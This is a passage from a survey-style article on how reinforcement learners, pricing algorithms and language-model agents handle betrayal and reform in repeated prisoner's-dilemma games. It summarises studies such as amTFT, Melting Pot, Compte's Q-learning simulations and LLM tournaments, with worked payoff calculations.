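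In the Apple-Pear game, one player earns 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other has the opposite preferences. Players lose 0.01 points for each step. A cooperative player takes only the fruit it prefers, while a defecting player takes both kinds whenever the reward exceeds the points lost by walking there. In Fruit Gathering, apples are worth 1 point to either player, and each player can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for 20 frames, so a defecting player fires often and a cooperative player rarely does.

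Wang and colleagues first trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy for each game by varying how much each player's points counted in the training reward. They mixed the two policies in different proportions to produce intermediate degrees of cooperation. They then trained a neural network to estimate a partner's degree of cooperation from a sequence of recent game states. During play, the agent adjusts its degree of cooperation towards the latest estimate and adds a small margin. With this margin, two agents that both started by defecting reached full cooperation in both games, because each kept trying to cooperate slightly more than the other. Against a partner that never cooperates, the agent loses little by offering the margin.

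Wang and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that alternated between the cooperative and defecting policies. The partner switched every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering, and the agent didn't know when. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always defected. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent resisted exploitation and sought cooperation where possible.

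But an agent could pass both comparisons without noticing any switch. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that chooses its moves by coin flip against a partner that cooperates half the time averages 2.25 points per round, more than the 1.5 it would get by always cooperating. Together the two players average 4.5, more than the 3.5 they would get if the agent always defected. The agent would pass both comparisons with any other prisoner's dilemma payoffs too.

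Better evidence comes from a separate test with partners that didn't change. In that test, the network's estimates rose almost linearly with the partner's true degree of cooperation. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell when partners switched quickly, but they give no figures. They explain that the agent needs several episodes to detect a change, and the partner may have changed again by the time the agent has adjusted.

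The settings for Fruit Gathering suggest how long the agent takes to respond to a switch. The network uses the last 50 states, so for 25 steps after a switch, most of its evidence is out of date. The agent also moves only 2% of the way towards the network's estimate in each step. If the estimate changes in proportion to the share of new behaviour in those 50 states, the agent takes about 60 steps to get halfway from full cooperation to full defection. A partner that switches every 100 steps would by then be more than halfway through its defection phase.

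### Adding up what the partner has gained

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), an agent that responds to defection without identifying the partner's type. It learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy before the game. During the game, it estimates how much more the partner gained from each action than the partner would have gained by cooperating, and keeps a running total. When the total passes a threshold, amTFT defects for *k* rounds, choosing *k* so that the partner loses more than *α* times what it gained (*α* > 1). It then resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

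With the standard payoffs, a threshold of 0 and *α* at 1.5, amTFT responds to each defection, which gains the partner 2 points, by defecting for two rounds. Cooperative moves don't reduce its running total of the partner's gains from defecting, so a partner can't build up credit before a betrayal. The betrayal lag is therefore 1, however long the partner cooperated first.

However, amTFT cooperates again in every third round. Against a delayed defector, its payoffs after the switch are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, an average of 0.67, which is below the security level of 1. The defector averages 2.33, less than the 3 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate, so a self-interested partner has good reason not to defect as long as enough rounds remain. The punishment does not change how a scripted opponent plays. If the partner defects for 100 rounds after the switch, amTFT cooperates in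 34 of them.

Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a defector could exploit amTFT infinitely often in an endless game, and suggest raising *α* after each punishment. If each punishment were twice as long as the last, starting at two rounds, amTFT would cooperate only 6 times in those 100 rounds. But a partner that reformed after the sixth defection would have to wait 64 rounds for amTFT to cooperate again, compared with two under the original rule. AER, the trust model that requires more cooperative moves after each betrayal, has the same trade-off.

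The threshold creates another trade-off. At a threshold of 5, amTFT overlooks two defections and punishes the third. This makes it more tolerant of accidents, but the total doesn't fade with time, so even accidents far apart add up. If a partner defects only by accident, in 1% of rounds, amTFT punishes that partner about once every 300 rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in a game called Coins. A player earns 1 point for each coin it collects, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. Against a constant defector, amTFT scored 16 fewer points than another defector did, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 fewer. Two amTFT players earned 63 points each, close to the 68 that two cooperators earned. The tournament also included a version of grim trigger, but no delayed defector. In a separate experiment, a selfish learner trained against amTFT learned to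 cooperate, whereas one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. The training games had no known last round.

### Both kinds of switch in one benchmark

Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners, includes a late betrayal and a late reform. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes ten scenarios for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In scenario 7, the partner cooperates for a while and then defects. In scenario 8, the partner defects until the agent punishes it by defecting, and then plays tit-for-tat. Scenario 9 is the same, except that the partner occasionally defects by accident while playing tit-for-tat.

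Two players move around a map and collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive the standard payoffs, weighted by the resources they hold. Each player starts with one resource of each kind, so a player that collects five more cooperation resources gets the average payoff of someone who cooperates with probability 6/7. Neither player can see what the other holds, so an agent has to infer its partner's choice from the resources it sees the partner collect or from its own payoff. The game lasts at least 1,000 steps and then ends at random.

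Scenario 8 requires the agent to defect first and cooperate later. An agent that always cooperates never triggers the partner's reform, while one that always defects triggers it but benefits little. Agapiou and colleagues advise that an agent can safely cooperate once it has verified that its partner is cooperating consistently. Taken literally, this advice could leave both players defecting. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates consistently only if the agent does, so the agent has to risk cooperating before it can verify that the partner will.

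*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for six agents in these scenarios. Four used the language model GPT-4, including the agent also called Hypothetical Minds. The other two, PPO and OPRE, were reinforcement learners, and the OPRE scores came from the Melting Pot researchers. The table shows average reward per game and includes two scenarios without a planned switch for comparison.

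| Agent | Constant defector | Tit-for-tat | Scenario 7: late betrayal | Scenario 8: reform after punishment | Scenario 9: reform with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | 21.9 | 52.5 | 20.9 | 42.1 | 45.3 |
| PlanReAct | 22.5 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 36.8 | 40.6 |
| Reflexion | 22.1 | 33.9 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| ReAct | 24.0 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| OPRE | 34.5 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 46.7 |
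| PPO | 9.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 15.1 |

The four language-model agents rank in opposite order in scenarios 7 and 8. Hypothetical Minds did best of the four with the partner that reformed and worst with the one that betrayed it. This could be chance, since there are only four agents and some of the gaps between them are small, but we would also expect it if the agents differed mainly in how readily they offered cooperation.

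Total scores also depend on how quickly an agent collects resources, which Cross and colleagues suggest is one reason OPRE scored highly. Comparing each agent's own scores across partners partly avoids this problem. Hypothetical Minds earned no more from the late betrayer than from a partner that defected throughout, so it either gained little while the partner cooperated or lost as much after the switch as it had gained before. The other three language-model agents earned 11% to 18% more from the late betrayer than from the constant defector. In scenario 8, the bad start reduced Hypothetical Minds' score to 80% of what it earned from a partner that played tit-for-tat from the beginning.

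OPRE's first place in scenario 7 is weak evidence that it noticed the switch. It earned only 8% more from tit-for-tat than from the constant defector, although sustained cooperation should have roughly doubled its score. OPRE probably defected most of the time. That is the best reply to a scripted betrayal, and it would also explain why OPRE gained so little from the reform in scenario 8. Its higher score in scenario 9 fits this explanation less well.

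### Testing guesses about the partner

The agent in Hypothetical Minds explicitly checks its model of the partner against the partner's choices. A language model writes several hypotheses about the partner's strategy and uses each to predict the partner's next choice. Each prediction moves the hypothesis's score 30% of the way towards 1 if it is correct, or towards −1 if it is wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis only while its score is at least 0.7.

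If scores start at zero, a hypothesis needs four correct predictions in a row to qualify. One wrong prediction then lowers even a perfect score to 0.4, which disqualifies the hypothesis. The rule therefore quickly rejects the hypothesis that a late betrayer is a cooperator, so slow scoring can't explain the poor result in scenario 7.

After rejecting a hypothesis, the agent relies on the newest one if no other qualifies. The language model writes this new hypothesis from the whole history of encounters, so a long good phase could still lead it to describe the partner too favourably. The agent might also have recognised the betrayal and kept offering cooperation in the hope of winning the partner back, which worked in scenario 8. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

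In a version of rock-paper-scissors, Cross and colleagues found that the same agent coped well with early switches. In one scenario, three quarters of the opponents changed their choice after the first encounter and then kept the new one. Hypothetical Minds averaged 48.5 there, close to the 50.5 to 63.8 it earned against opponents that never changed. The agent had seen only one misleading encounter, so this is an easier test than a betrayal after a long period of cooperation. All these results come from a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, and newer models could behave differently.

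### Fast adaptation and extortion

An agent can also learn to identify its partner without a separate detection network or written hypotheses. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks with a memory of the whole game to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed policy. Each fixed policy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents were not told which partner they faced.

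An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to work out how its partner responded and adopt the best reply within a single game. The network's weights did not change during the game, so the agent adapted using only the moves it had observed.

This adaptability made the agent vulnerable to extortion, in which a player rewards its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping most of the gains. With the standard payoffs, for example, a player can extort its partner by cooperating with these probabilities.

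| Outcome of the previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

An extorter's partner ends up with 1 point per round if it always defects and 1.91 if it always cooperates, in which case the extorter gets 3.73. An agent that looks for the best reply will therefore cooperate, even though the extorter's gain over mutual defection is three times its own. The same tactic would earn nothing extra from an agent that always defects, because that agent doesn't respond to incentives.

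Weis and colleagues froze one of their adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a player that defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. With a standard training algorithm, the extorter averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than mutual cooperation pays, which left the frozen agent with at most 0.5. They also tried an algorithm of their own, with which the extorter averaged about 0.9 but still took the larger share.

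When two extorters trained against each other, their attempts to extract cooperation made both more cooperative. With the standard algorithm, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Agents that trained on the full mix of learners and fixed policies reached cooperation with either algorithm. But when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies, or told each agent what partner it had, the learners ended in mutual defection. Being open to extortion therefore seems to have helped these learners reach cooperation, even though it lowered the frozen agent's reward.

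An extorter differs from a delayed defector because it responds to the agent throughout the game. The fixed policies in the training mix also kept the same five probabilities for all 100 rounds, so the agents had no practice with a policy that changed on schedule. Even so, this kind of training could help them respond to one. An ideal learner might estimate each of the five probabilities of cooperation separately, starting at one half. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, a first defection would barely change its estimate that the partner cooperates after both have cooperated, which would fall to about 96%. But the learner would have no record yet of what this partner does after a betrayal. If the partner defected again, the estimate for that situation would fall from one half to one third, and after another defection it would fall to one quarter. The 50 cooperative rounds would not slow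 this drop because they are evidence only about what the partner does after mutual cooperation.

The same learner would not resume cooperation with a scripted delayed cooperator, because defection is still the best reply to a script. In the mixed training, the agents defected heavily against fixed policies they had identified as unlike tit-for-tat. The learner would have a reason to cooperate only if its partner, after switching to cooperation, answered defection with defection.

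## Can reinforcement learners return to cooperation after a bad start?

A partner that answers defection with defection gives a learner a reason to cooperate, but it also makes a bad start harder to recover from. Once both players are defecting, whichever cooperates first loses points unless the other cooperates too. Some fixed policies escape mutual defection within a round or two, but reinforcement learners can remain in it for thousands of rounds, depending on how fast they learn, how much they explore and what payoff they initially expect from cooperating.

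### Four fixed policies after one defection

Suppose two players with the same policy have been cooperating, and one of them defects once by accident. The table shows what happens next, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The first letter in each pair is the move of the player that made the mistake.

| Policy of both players | Accident | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
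|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Grim trigger | DC | CD | DD | DD |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if the partner forgives at once | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC |

After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. With grim trigger, the player that made the mistake cooperates once more, because its partner has not yet defected, and then both defect forever. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, so mutual cooperation returns three rounds after the accident on average.

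Two players using win-stay lose-shift always return to cooperation two rounds after one of them defects. The defector earns 5 and repeats its move, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

Two tit-for-tat players who both start out defecting never stop, and neither do two grim players. From the same start, two generous players reach mutual cooperation after 4.2 rounds on average, and two win-stay lose-shift players reach it in the next round.

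Win-stay lose-shift is a weak deterrent because it restores cooperation so quickly. A player that defects on purpose earns 5 points and then 1, the same total of 6 it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation. If it values early points even slightly more than later ones, it gains by defecting.

### How learned values keep both players defecting

A Q-learner keeps a value for each action, which estimates how well it will do if it takes that action now. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that had no memory of past moves, so each had just one value for cooperating and one for defecting. A learner takes the action with the higher value, except that in a share *ε* of rounds it experiments by choosing at random. It then updates the value of the action it took:

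new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × [(1 − *δ*) × payoff + *δ* × highest current value].

The learning rate, *α*, sets how fast values change, and the discount factor, *δ*, sets how much future payoffs count. In Compte's main example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 2.5 while the cooperator loses 0.5.

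Compte started both learners with a value of 1 for defecting and 0.95 for cooperating, as if they had already had some bad experience. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.95, and one learner experiments with cooperation while the other defects. The experimenter's value for cooperating falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Its partner earns 2.5 by defecting, so the partner's value for defecting rises from 1 to 1.04. Both learners are now further from cooperating.

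If both learners happen to try cooperating in the same round, each earns 2, and the value of cooperating rises from 0.95 to 1, level with defecting. A second such round would put it ahead. With *α* at 0.1, it takes seven such rounds to put it ahead, even if nothing lowers the value in between.

Such coincidences are rare. When *ε* is 0.1, each learner cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds, so both do so in one round out of 400. A learner exploring this way cooperates alone 19 times for every time its partner does the same, and each time it cooperates alone lowers the value it assigns to cooperating. More exploration and faster learning both help the pair escape mutual defection. The table shows the share of 10,000-round games in which they escaped at least once, with the average payoff per round in brackets.

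| Learning rate | *ε* = 0.05 | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.01) |
| 0.3 | 6% (1.03) | 20% (1.06) | 86% (1.04) |
| 0.5 | 27% (1.11) | 92% (1.16) | 100% (1.07) |

The payoffs stay close to 1 even where nearly every pair escaped mutual defection, because the settings that help learners escape also make their cooperation fragile. With this game's payoffs, the amount above 1 is roughly the share of rounds in which both learners cooperated, so the highest payoff in the table corresponds to mutual cooperation in about 16% of rounds.

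Compte also tested a single learner against a fixed partner, which removes the need for two learners to experiment together. The partner behaves like a slow, random version of tit-for-tat. While it is cooperating, it has a 1% chance of switching to defection each time the learner cooperates and a 5% chance each time the learner defects. While it is defecting, it can switch back only when the learner cooperates, with a 5% chance each time, so restoring its cooperation takes 20 cooperative moves on average.

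In the version where a player earns 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0.5 for being exploited, a player that always cooperated would average 1.75. Learners that started with the partner in its bad state averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 across twelve combinations of learning rate and exploration. Part of the reason is that the learner is usually defecting when the partner returns to cooperating. The learner then earns 2.5, which sharply raises the value it assigns to defecting. It keeps defecting, and the partner soon stops cooperating again.

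### Why a short lapse is easier to repair than a bad start

In Compte's simulations, learners that had recently cooperated often recovered from a run of defections. Their values for both actions were still well above 1. Mutual defection has a payoff of 1, so each round of it lowered the value of defecting and made cooperation look better by comparison. This happened to both learners at once, so they had a chance to resume cooperating in the same round without experimenting.

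During recovery, one learner usually switched before the other and lost points, so the pair often went through what Compte calls a disorganised phase, mostly mutual and one-sided defection. This phase tended to bring the two learners' values closer together, which made a simultaneous return to cooperation more likely, but it also lowered the values overall. If it lasted too long, the values fell to about 1, mutual defection stopped being disappointing, and the pair was trapped. In one run, the learners left a trap in round 2,120, moved back and forth between cooperation and disorder, and then fell into another trap.

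A pair with a good history can therefore return to cooperation in a way that a pair with a bad start cannot. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found similar cycles between cooperation and defection in memoryless Q-learners when mutual cooperation was attractive enough. Retaliation could not have caused these cycles, because the learners could not remember what their partner had done. Compte notes that in the mathematical model behind that result, the learners never experiment at the same time, so a pair that starts badly can never recover.

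Shared luck can also help two learners escape mutual defection. In other simulations, Compte made the payoffs random. Each player received either 5 or nothing, minus any cost of cooperating, and the chance of receiving 5 rose with the number of players who cooperated. When both players always had the same luck, they cooperated with each other in 48% of rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and *ε* of 0.05. When their luck was independent, they did so in 5%. A run of bad luck during mutual defection lowers the value a learner assigns to defecting. If this happens to both learners at once, they may try cooperating together. With independent luck, one learner usually turns to cooperation while the other is still defecting.

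### A small bias towards cooperation

Compte then asked whether a learner would do better with a built-in bias towards cooperating. A biased learner cooperates whenever its value for cooperating, plus a fixed bonus, exceeds its value for defecting. The table uses the same payoffs as the first example, with *α* at 0.5 and *ε* at 0.1. Every pair started with values that favoured defection.

| First learner's bonus | Second learner's bonus | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
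|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

A bonus of 0.04 benefits a learner even if its partner has none, because the learner gains more from shorter periods of mutual defection than it loses to extra exploitation. With a bonus of 0.08, the partner learns that it can defect on the lenient learner in half of all rounds, and the lenient learner's average payoff falls to 0.5, half its security level of 1. The useful range of leniency is therefore narrow.

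The benefit of a bonus also depends on the game. When the exploited player's payoff is higher, learners escape from mutual defection more easily on their own. In games of 100,000 rounds where that payoff was 0.5 instead of −0.5, Compte found that neither learner gained from any bonus.

Designers could adjust exploration instead. *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) reports simulations in which exploration is a strategic choice and finds that it hampers cooperation between Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to predict whether memoryless learners end up cooperating or defecting, provided they explore enough at first and then stop.

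### Learners that remember the last round

A memoryless learner has a single value for cooperating, so whenever its cooperation is exploited, that counts against cooperating in every situation. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies two Q-learners that remember the previous round. Each learner has separate values for cooperating and defecting after each of the four possible outcomes, eight in all. It can learn that cooperating works after mutual defection, even if cooperating fails after the learner has been exploited.

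In the game Ding and colleagues used, each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1.2 and the cooperator lost 0.2. Each pair played 4 million rounds before any measurement, and the learners experimented in 1% of rounds during the measurement.

Learners that updated their value estimates slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight (learning rate 0.1, discount factor 0.9) mostly cooperated. When one of them tried defecting, both usually defected in the next round and cooperated in the one after, which is the same sequence as in the table for win-stay lose-shift. Learners that updated quickly and gave future rewards less weight (learning rate 0.9, discount factor 0.5) settled into mutual defection and almost never rebuilt cooperation.

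Between these extremes, at 0.5 and 0.9, learners often went straight back to cooperating after being exploited. This quick return encouraged their partners to exploit them more often, and once both had defected, they usually kept defecting. Ding and colleagues therefore regard tolerance of exploitation as a sign that cooperation may be about to break down. Their analysis puts the edge of the cooperative region at a learning rate of 0.51 for this discount factor, which matches the simulations well.

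Slow learning helped here, while Compte's slowest learners never escaped. The two results are compatible because the learners and the time allowed were different. In a memoryless pair, only a few coincidences raise the value of cooperating, so each coincidence must have a large effect. A pair with memory needs stable values so that each player can predict how the other will respond. The pair with memory also had 400 times as long to find cooperation before Ding and colleagues began measuring, and it experimented in 10% of rounds for part of that time.

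### Starting values that lead out of mutual defection

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that learners with a one-round memory can go from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift. The proof covers self-play, in which both players use and update the same set of values. In the simplest version, the learners do not explore, and they pass through three stages.

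1. Both defect in every round. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards what permanent mutual defection is worth. If the value of cooperating in that situation started higher, it eventually comes out ahead, and both players cooperate.
2. Both still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls until cooperating looks better.
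3. Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation, and they continue to do so.

Each step requires certain starting values, given here on a scale where permanent mutual defection is worth 0 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 1. With a discount factor of *γ*, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 0 and *γ*/(1 + *γ*), and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between *γ*/(1 + *γ*) and 1. The starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must also exceed that of defecting after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 in their experiments, so *γ*/(1 + *γ*) was 0.375.

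Recovery depends on the lower limit of 0. These learners begin by defecting, but the value they assign to cooperation is still higher than the value of defecting forever. If a run of exploited moves had already pushed that value below 0, a pair without exploration would never leave the first stage. The theorem therefore covers learners that start by defecting, but only if they have not yet had the bad experiences that make Compte's learners give up.

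Learners that explore still reach a cooperative policy with high probability if they explore rarely and learn slowly enough. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, they never did so when they chose the lower-valued action in 20% of rounds. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner against a partner that moves at random to get suitable starting values. Such a partner cooperates half the time, so the learner comes to prefer defecting, but its estimates of future rewards stay optimistic. They trained a neural network this way for 500 steps and then had it play against itself. It reached win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

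Ding and colleagues' learners each had their own values, which started near 0, the payoff for mutual defection in that game. Slow, far-sighted pairs still reached cooperation, so long exploration can apparently replace optimistic starting values. Bertrand and colleagues also cite simulations in which learners with separate values cooperated most of the time, though they kept changing strategy.

Shared values make recovery much easier because both players become willing to cooperate at the same moment. Similarly, all four agents in the Tower experiment stopped being greedy at the same time.

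The payoffs also matter. Win-stay lose-shift can be a stable outcome only if the discount factor exceeds

(payoff for defecting on a cooperator − payoff for mutual cooperation) / (payoff for mutual cooperation − payoff for mutual defection).

The gain from one defection, divided by the loss from the single round of mutual defection that follows, is 0.125 in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments and 0.2 in Ding and colleagues' game. With the standard payoffs, this ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so the discount factor, which is always below 1, cannot exceed it.

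Win-stay lose-shift therefore can't be a stable outcome of this kind of learning in the standard game. Bertrand and colleagues list only two other stable policies for learners in self-play with a one-round memory, always defect and grim trigger. With the standard payoffs, two grim trigger players can sustain cooperation if they give future payoffs enough weight, but they never cooperate again after a single defection. So the strongest evidence that Q-learners can recover comes from games in which defection is much less tempting than in the standard one.

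### Pricing algorithms after a forced price cut

Economists study the same question in markets, where cooperation between sellers means keeping prices high at customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used Q-learners as experimental subjects in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and pricing games in *Q-Learning to Cooperate* (2018). In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), they let pricing algorithms learn to charge high prices and then forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both later returned to high prices.

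This is a clear case of punishment followed by recovery, but it follows a good start. The algorithms could take past prices into account, and their exploration had faded as they learned. By the time of the forced cut, they had already settled on how to respond to such a cut. The test is therefore closer to the accident between two win-stay lose-shift players than to a test of two learners that have never cooperated.

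Compte tested a bad start in a similar market, with memoryless learners that kept exploring. Two sellers chose among seven prices from 1.4 to 2.0. If both charged 1.4, the competitive price, each earned 1.97 per round, and if both charged 1.9, each earned 3.53. The learners began with values that favoured the lowest price. Over 100,000 rounds, both charged it 60% of the time, and they averaged about 2.25 per round, less than a fifth of the way from the competitive profit to the best joint profit. When one seller tried a higher price, the other earned more at the low price and learned to favour it more strongly.

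Bertrand and colleagues point out that memoryless learners can cooperate without any ability to retaliate, so high prices alone don't show that algorithms have learned to punish price cuts. Researchers can test for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price and checking whether the other seller responds and whether the old price returns.

### Defecting first on purpose

Early defection has so far been an accident or a failure to learn, but it can also protect cooperation when players can leave their partners. Suppose everyone cooperates with a new partner from the first round, and nobody knows how a newcomer treated earlier partners. A player could then defect, leave, find another cooperator and defect again, earning 5 points every round.

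That stops working if every new partnership begins with a few rounds of mutual defection, known as a hazing or trust-building period. A player that defects on an established partner gains 2 points at once, but if the partnership ends, it must repeat the opening rounds with someone else, getting 1 point per round instead of 3. With only one opening round, the player loses the same 2 points later, so a player that prefers early points would still cheat. Two opening rounds are enough to deter cheating if the discount factor is above about 0.62.

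Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) found in *Defection at First Sight* that Q-learners can discover such an opening. They simulated 20 learners playing the standard game in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, either partner could leave, and unpaired learners were matched at random. The learners knew nothing about a new partner. They learned one policy for the first round together and another for all later rounds, when their choice could depend on the partner's last move. They also learned when to stay and when to leave.

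Learning passed through five phases.

| Episodes | What the learners came to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Defected in the first round with a new partner, then mostly stayed |
| 100 to 10,000 | Defected more in later rounds, and either left defectors or left everyone |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Mostly left partners that defected after the first round |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Replaced constant defection in later rounds with unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat |
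| After 1 million | Kept defecting first and cooperating later |

Mutual cooperation rose to about 75% of outcomes after 5 million episodes and stayed near that level. A pair that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of an episode would reach 95%, so the opening defection explains only a small part of the shortfall. About a quarter of the learners were still changing partners after each round.

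In the comparison with random matching, the learners quickly learned to defect. Russell and colleagues conclude that choosing partners is the key to cooperation. But if random matching meant a new partner in every round, it removed both repeated play and the choice to leave. A version with permanent pairs would show how much of the cooperation came from being able to leave.

The learners' single round of hazing is shorter than it should be in theory. Russell and colleagues build on Berker and Conitzer's work on two-player games that restart whenever someone deviates, and they note that one opening defection can't sustain cooperation in those games with these payoffs. In their simulation, a player lost more by leaving than it would have from a restart, because cooperators had paired up and stayed together, and a player that left was likely to meet another defector.

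When Russell and colleagues let learners use separate policies in the first, second and later rounds, most defected in the first two rounds and cooperated afterwards. This pattern should deter cheating more strongly, yet mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. The researchers suggest that the larger number of possible strategies and the frequent changes of partner made it harder to learn which behaviour brought higher rewards over time.

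Tit-for-tat alone could not have produced the recovery. Two learners that both defect in the first round and then copy each other will keep defecting unless one of them experiments. Recovery requires a learner to cooperate after seeing a defection, as the unconditional cooperators did. They often protected themselves by leaving partners that defected in later rounds, so they didn't need to retaliate.

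Nearly every agent in this population defects in the first round, so an opening defection reveals little about a partner. An agent that abandoned every partner who defected in the first round would rarely reach the cooperative rounds. A later defection is much more informative, and the learners treated it differently. They could not plan a betrayal for the end of an episode because their policies could not depend on how many rounds were left.

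## How do language models respond to betrayal and to a partner that reforms?

A language model can change its behaviour in the round after a betrayal, whereas Q-learners can take thousands of rounds to change how they play. Before each move, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and both players' moves so far, and the model replies with its choice. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the game, so all its information about its partner has to be in the prompt. Hypothetical Minds also worked this way, with extra steps for testing its guesses.

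A model with a given prompt is therefore strictly a fixed policy, although it can respond to patterns in a long history much as a learner would. Changing one sentence of the prompt can produce a different policy, so a betrayal lag or recovery lag measured in such a test describes the combination of model and prompt.

### One defection at the start

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. Like grim trigger, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It went back to cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own helped in another game, where the fair solution was to take turns.

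GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this result is mainly of historical interest. It also reflects less badly on the model than it first appears to, because the partner was a script that never punished defection. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates with this partner in all nine later rounds scores 18 fewer points than one who keeps defecting.

Some newer models can be just as unforgiving. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament among Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini-3-flash, GPT-5-mini, Kimi-k2, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-max. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. The game ends at random, and the players know the chance that it will continue.

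In five of the ten printed matches between Gemini and DeepSeek, both models cooperated in every round, for a total of 29 rounds. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in the first round while Gemini cooperated, and the two never cooperated in the same round afterwards. The table shows up to six rounds of each of these five matches.

| Match | DeepSeek's moves | Gemini's moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D C D D D D | C D D D D D |
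| 2 | D C D C D C | C D D D D D |
| 3 | D D C D D D | C D D C D D |
| 4 | D D D D D | C D D D D |
| 5 | D C D D D D | C D D D D D |

DeepSeek tried cooperating again in four of these matches. Gemini had five chances to respond to renewed cooperation and cooperated only once, in match 3, but by then DeepSeek had gone back to defecting. In the other four matches, Gemini played exactly like grim trigger. The opening round decided the outcome of all ten matches, though ten matches between one pair of models are a small sample.

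Across the whole tournament, Qwen3-max averaged 1.867 points per round and DeepSeek-v3.2 came last with 1.648. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini (1.836) outscored both grim trigger (1.811) and tit-for-tat (1.782). These averages don't show how a model handles betrayal, because a model that opens with a defection can lose many points against partners that never forgive it, even if it would respond sensibly to a partner that betrayed it later.

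Yue and colleagues also calculate a betrayal rate, which is how often a model defects in the round after its partner cooperates. They find that some models cooperate often and rarely betray, while others are more opportunistic. But under this measure, a refusal to forgive also counts as a betrayal. In match 2, DeepSeek defected first, yet Gemini's betrayal rate was 100% because it defected after both of the cooperative moves DeepSeek made before the final round. The rate would have to exclude rounds after the partner's first defection to separate betrayal from slow recovery.

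### An opponent that changes strategy in mid-game

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against an opponent whose strategy changed partway through a game with the standard payoffs, which most of these studies don't do. They also gave the task to ten people, who knew nothing about the opponents' strategies. They don't name the language models they used.

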